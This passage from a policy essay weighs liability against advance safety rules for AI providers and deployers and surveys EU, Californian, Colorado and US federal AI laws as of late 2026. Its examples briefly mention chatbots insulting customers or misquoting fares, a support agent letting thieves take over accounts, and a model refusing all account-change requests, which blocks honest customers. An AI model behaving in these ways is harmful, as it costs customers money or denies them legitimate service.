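Both models assume that safety already pays. In Laufer and colleagues' first example, a safer product automatically earns more revenue, and in Tsoy's model it saves deployers the cost of accidents. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Neither model includes a deployer that treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their formulas.

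In Tsoy's formula, a deployer that sees no accident cost sets *b* at zero, so its target *k*ₘ is also zero. It adds no safety training and won't pay more for a safer model. The provider then can't recover the cost of safety work, so it does none beyond the model's baseline. Competition doesn't help, because no deployer expects safety to lower its costs. The same happens if the deployer knows about the harm but expects other people to bear all of it.

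A floor for deployers could restore the missing demand. If the deployers in the example had to reach 100, a safer model would lower their compliance costs, so they would pay for one even if they thought the rule was pointless. The provider would again invest 625, and each deployer would add 75. If the regulator instead required only the provider to collect 2,500 examples, deployers would add nothing, and the total would be 50.

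A weak rule for deployers is less likely to backfire when companies would invest nothing in safety without it. Laufer and colleagues point out that a rule can't lower investment that is already zero. Their warning that weak rules can reduce safety investment applies mainly to failures that the market already pays companies to prevent.

A deployer may face both kinds of failure in the same product. Tsoy shows that companies can decide separately how much to invest in each safety property. Travel agencies might therefore compete hard to stop their chatbots from insulting customers, which customers notice, and spend nothing on preventing a rare theft of customer accounts. If the regulator's test measured only insults, a single minimum standard for safety could then reduce the provider's work on preventing insults without improving protection against account theft.

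## When advance rules do better than market pressure, and whom they should bind

A deployer that sees no risk won't pay for a safer model, but a legal minimum can make it act as if it saw the risk. This helps only if lawmakers know roughly what to require and of whom. They can get both wrong, so an advance rule isn't automatically better than letting customers leave and victims sue.

### Shavell's four tests

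*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and rules. One is who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its own dangers and costs better than any official, it can choose better precautions, provided it expects to pay for the harm it does. Another is whether the company could pay for that harm, because the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on a company that can't pay damages.

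The third test is how likely victims are to sue, and the last is administrative cost. Courts mostly cost money after something has gone wrong, whereas officials have to check careful companies as well as careless ones. Knowledge and administrative cost therefore tend to favour liability, while the risks that damages go unpaid or that victims don't sue tend to favour rules.

### Wrong fares and stolen accounts

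A chatbot that misquotes an airline's fares harms customers often, but only a little each time. The airline knows its fares and hears the complaints, so it can judge the problem better than an official could, and it can easily compensate customers. Few of them would hire a lawyer over a few hundred dollars, but they can complain, go to a small-claims tribunal as Jake Moffatt did, or switch airlines.

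Inspections would be a poor use of money here. Suppose officials checked 10,000 such chatbots a year at $5,000 each, for a total of $50 million. If each chatbot cost five customers $800 apiece a year, the total harm would be $40 million, so the inspections would cost more than they could save.

The provider doesn't know the airline's fares, so a rule telling it to prevent fare errors would achieve little. If the provider's model often invents answers, airlines will notice and some will switch providers. Customers don't always notice errors, though, so a cheap rule, such as a duty to keep records of conversations, might be worthwhile even when the harms are small.

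Now suppose that thieves take over customers' accounts and use them to trick the customers' friends into sending money. This harm is rare and large, and many of the victims aren't the deployer's customers. The deployer has probably never seen it happen. An authority that collected reports from a thousand deployers would know more about how often it happens, but less about any one company's software. A start-up couldn't pay for the harm, and the friends might never learn that an AI agent had let the thieves in. Only administrative cost clearly favours liability, because an advance rule would require every deployer to comply every year to prevent a harm that nearly all of them will never cause.

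The provider knows its model much better than officials do, which favors liability over advance rules. But it might be unable to pay if one flaw caused $20 million of harm at each of a thousand deployers, and the victims would struggle to trace their losses to a model. There are also few providers to inspect, so the $50 million that pays for 10,000 chatbot inspections could instead pay for a $5 million inspection of each of ten providers.

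| What each test favours | Knowledge | Ability to pay | Chance of a lawsuit | Administrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, wrong fares | Liability | Liability | Mixed | Liability |
| Provider, wrong fares | Liability | Liability | Mixed | Mixed |
| Deployer, stolen accounts | Mixed | Rule, if the deployer is small | Rule | Liability |
| Provider, stolen accounts | Liability | Rule, if many deployers share the flaw | Rule | Rule |

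Officials who know less than the provider shouldn't tell it how to train a model. They can still require it to test for particular dangers, let outsiders check the results, and tell deployers what it learns.

Shavell thought societies had mostly chosen sensibly by leaving typical accidents to liability and regulating activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), showed why it is generally best to use both. Regulators don't know each company's risk, so their rules fit some companies badly. Liability is too weak when companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. A rule can set a minimum for everyone, and liability then gives a deployer that knows it is unusually dangerous a reason to do more. This works only if companies that obey the rule can still be sued.

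### The cheapest cost avoider

Shavell's tests help decide whether to have a rule, but not which company in a supply chain it should bind. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call that party the *cheapest cost avoider*.

For a flaw in the model itself, the rule should usually bind the provider. In the running example, one shared test of the model costs $500 per deployer, while each deployer's own safeguard costs $8,000 a year.

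Other risks can be controlled only by the deployer. Suppose a customer asks the support agent to change the email address on an account. The request could come from the account's owner or from a thief, and the wording can be identical. Only the deployer can check who is asking or decide whether the agent may change addresses at all. The provider could train its model to refuse every such request, but that would also block honest customers.

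The provider also can't easily tell which customers need a safeguard. Suppose 10,000 companies use the model and only 1,000 let it alter accounts. If those 1,000 buy the $8,000 safeguard, they spend $8 million a year to prevent $10 million of harm. If the provider made all 10,000 buy it, they would spend $80 million to prevent the same $10 million.

If a deployer strips the safeguards out of an open-weight model, only the deployer can put them back.

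The party that can act most easily may not know that it should. A small clinic, for example, can switch off a dangerous function in a second but may not know that the function is dangerous. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed this problem in 1972 by asking who was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. For AI, this test often means giving the provider a duty to warn and the deployer a duty to act on the warning.

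European law now has a fairly clear example of dividing duties according to what each party controls. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A shop that makes product pictures with a badly protected image generator doesn't break the ban, because adding the protection was the provider's job.

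### What regulators don't know

One objection to making rules early is that officials may understand the risk no better than companies do. Suppose that half of 1,000 deployers have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $20 million harm, and the other half have a 1 in 10,000 chance. If officials can't tell the two groups apart and require the $8,000 safeguard everywhere, the rule costs $8 million a year and prevents $5.5 million of harm. It costs more than it saves, even though it would be worth having for the riskier half.

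Even when a rule for everybody isn't worthwhile, a rule limited to uses that show a rough sign of danger can be. Suppose officials require the safeguard only where an agent can change account details, and this rule covers 450 of the 500 dangerous deployers and 50 of the others. The cost falls to $4 million, and the rule prevents $4.55 million of harm.

Europe has had trouble working out what to require. Its AI Act relies on technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The EU postponed its rules for those systems partly because of these delays. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes were mostly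 cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. On this view, the real fault is that the Act demands too much.

Officials may not know what a rule costs either. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado drafted detailed AI rules without estimating what businesses would spend to comply. The Chamber represents those businesses and wants more time for them, but a regulator that hasn't compared costs with benefits can't show that its rule satisfies Hand's formula.

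Rules also become outdated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Two years after the Act became law, they had to amend it to deal with apps that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. Rules based on a technique or a model size will probably become outdated faster than rules based on a harm, though companies can more easily tell whether they have complied with a rule about technique or size.

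Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A duty that costs $100,000 a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales, but 0.001% for one with $10 billion. The European Union cited the burden on smaller enterprises when it softened a duty on AI providers and deployers to train their staff. They must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Exempting small companies protects competition, but they are also the companies least able to compensate the people they harm.

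### Learning about harm by using AI

Another argument against early rules is that some harms are discovered only when people use a system. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that if regulators learn about harms this way, faster adoption is often better because it reveals problems sooner. The argument is stronger if companies can stop using the technology once they find a problem.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had reached a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and damage is hard to undo once companies depend on the technology, so it is best to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. A more productive technology can call for slower adoption if its potential damage grows with its productivity. They also find that a rule applied equally to every sector helps but is generally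 not enough.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether more use produces more information, which depends on the type of failure. If 50 deployers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm in a year, there is only a 5% chance that any of them will reveal it that year. With 1,000 deployers the chance is 63%, which supports Gans's side. But if the deployers share one flaw that affects all of them or none, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, adding deployers doesn't make discovery more likely. It only raises the loss, from $1 billion with 50 deployers to $20 billion with 1,000.

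Learning through use therefore works much better for wrong fares than for a flaw shared by a whole industry. It also works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, which are harder to correct. If deployers don't report their failures, regulators learn very little even from rapid adoption, so a reporting rule could be useful even to people who want to wait before making other rules.

### Lawmakers also wait for disasters

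Advance rules often arrive after a disaster too. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing its safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people. No law required a safety test, and officials could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

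Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had pushed for drug reform for years, but his bill was struggling until the thalidomide news broke.

In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers, after treads had separated on the road. Ford had already been replacing tyres in other countries. American regulators eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 deaths. Within three months of the recall, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which required manufacturers to tell the regulator about foreign recalls and send it regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints.

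Like companies, voters and politicians can be short-sighted, reacting to vivid events much as homeowners react to floods. But a statute stays in force when attention fades, whereas many homeowners let their insurance lapse. The 1938 law was still in force in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

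A rule that lasts may still not be good enough. The TREAD Act was in force throughout the years when GM's ignition switches and Takata's airbags were killing people. The regulator had reports of deaths but didn't see the pattern in time.

Colorado tried to act before a disaster when, in 2024, it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required providers and deployers to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems. After heavy industry lobbying and a lawsuit from Elon Musk's xAI, the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The law may simply have been too complicated, as the governor complained when he signed it. But companies can easily point to the cost of a rule, while the people it would have protected usually don't know that it would have helped them.

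### Getting markets to do more

Some proposals try to strengthen market pressure instead of replacing it, and the least demanding is disclosure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that buyers who can't judge a model's safety could watch for failures after its release, but then they and the public may suffer the harm first. If providers published comparable test results, a bank could at least avoid the worst model. Disclosure protects outsiders much less, because a buyer may knowingly choose a model that endangers them.

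Large buyers could set their own conditions. A government that buys AI for its offices can ask for tests and incident reports before it signs, and it has more reason than a private company to consider harm to citizens. If the provider improves a hosted model to win the contract, the provider's other customers will probably benefit too. But a government can influence only companies that want to sell to it, and its purchasing staff find rare failures as hard to judge as anyone else does.

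Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the level of safety it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better ways of checking models, and they could pay enough to attract specialists.

Under this arrangement, companies may prefer regulators as lenient as the auditors who praised the Peanut Corporation's plant. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators and revoke the licences of those that do badly. That could work for frequent failures, but the government would have little evidence about rare ones. If a careless regulator has 20 clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious harm in a given year, it has a 98% chance of a clean record that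 year.

California may soon test a version of this idea. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state enacted SB 813 in 2026. The bill's first draft would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a defence would encourage companies to seek certification, but weaken the liability that Shavell wanted to keep alongside rules.

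Friedman proposes that leading developers cover each other's unpaid damages. This would make use of what they know about one another, since they might notice recklessness that officials miss. But it does little about ordinary deployers, and developers could watch each other only if they were willing to share sensitive information with competitors.

Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about voluntary cooperation. They argue that developers are more likely to keep a promise to be careful if they trust each other and would lose little if a rival broke its promise. A legal minimum helps reduce that potential loss by limiting how far a rival can cut its safety spending.

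### The law in December 2026

Providers and deployers already face several of these duties. Some apply before any harm and others only afterwards.

| Law | Whom it binds | When the duty arises | Cause of underpricing it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | Before harm, with incident reports afterwards | Deployers know little about the model; outsiders bear losses |
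| EU AI Act, transparency | Both | Before harm | People don't know they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Both, from December 2027 | Mostly before harm | Companies neglect rare risks; outsiders bear losses |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | After harm | Victims bear losses and lack evidence |
| California's SB 53 | Providers of the most advanced models | Before harm, with incident reports afterwards | Outsiders know little about catastrophic risks |
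| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Both, from January 2027 | Before an AI-assisted decision and after a bad outcome | Deployers lack information; victims don't know AI was involved |

### Europe's rules for providers and deployers

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The duties bind the right company, since the provider can usually prevent harm from flaws in the model at the lowest cost.

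Deployers will face their main duties later. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers among the uses the Act calls "high-risk". A deployer of such a system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

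The delay comes with an exemption for providers that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline. They can generally keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies the cost of redoing finished products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline, and perhaps to put off a safety improvement large enough to count as a redesign.

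The postponement doesn't apply to every duty, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that transparency duties for both providers and deployers began on 2 August 2026. People must be able to find out that they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark AI-generated content, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on sale. Such notices don't make a system safer, but they can help a victim work out what went wrong and whom to complain to.

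The new Product Liability Directive applies after harm occurs. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

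The directive applies to makers of defective components as well as the maker of the finished product, so a provider may have to pay when its model causes an injury through somebody else's software. The provider can't limit this liability by contract. A deployer isn't liable merely for using a product, but it can become liable as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product.

That gives providers a stronger reason to prevent injuries, but the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not purely financial loss or discrimination. It also can't make an insolvent company pay.

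### American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop the most advanced models. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All of them must publish basic information about each new model they release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It puts no duties on deployers, and it defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers largely decide how much safety is enough, so the law does more to supply missing information than to strengthen weak incentives.

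Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. From January 2027, a company that supplies such a tool must tell deployers the tool's intended uses, known risks and limitations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Deployers must tell people that the tool is in use. If the decision goes against somebody, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the tool played, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

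This would help people like Derek Mobley and the other rejected applicants, who often can't tell whether software was involved. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also makes suppliers notify deployers of important updates and keep records of each version. GM's investigators would have solved their case years sooner if the company had kept such records of its ignition switch.

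Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the repealed law would have made companies run risk-management programmes and assess a system's likely impact. The new law doesn't require anyone to look for hidden failures before launch. A supplier only has to pass on what it knows, which gives it little reason to find out more. A company is exempt if it doesn't know its component is used in a tool the law covers, which may leave out many providers of general-purpose models.

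Under the new law, Colorado courts hearing lawsuits over unlawful discrimination will divide liability between supplier and deployer according to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own violations to the other. This should make each company account for more of the harm it causes. But victims may not be fully compensated if one company can't pay its share. Suppose they win $8 million and the court assigns 75% of the fault to a deployer with only $5 million. The deployer owes $6 million, so the victims end up $1 million short if the supplier pays only its own share.

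Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The privacy group EPIC criticises this approach to enforcement and the law's many exemptions in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Enforcement may also start late. In xAI's lawsuit, a federal court has barred the attorney general from acting until two weeks after it rules on the company's request to block the original law, and the order also covers the replacement law.

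### Federal plans to override the states

Congress is still considering whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

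The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced models to manage their risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents. Their duties would depend on their size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform standards instead of rules that vary by state. Targeted News Service reports that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

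Senators have discussed going further with a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government stop the release of unsafe models, and override state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Trump administration has put forward its own proposal against state rules, singling out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although the state had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

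A single national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty different state rules, and the case for it is strongest for providers because they sell the same model everywhere. But a federal law that bound only providers and cancelled state duties on deployers would leave nobody responsible for risks that arise when a company uses the model.

### Who must install the safeguard

The AI support agent in the running example falls outside most of these laws. Ordinary customer service isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Colorado's act excludes customer service triage and identity checks that prevent fraud. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover customers who lose only money. A $20 million theft is far below California's threshold, though combined losses could reach it if the same flaw led to thefts at dozens of deployers at once.

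In Europe, general data protection law does bind the deployer in advance, because it requires "appropriate" security for personal data. It doesn't specify whether that includes a second check before an AI agent changes an account. The deployer has to decide whether to buy the $8,000 safeguard, and the authorities will usually review that decision only after a breach.
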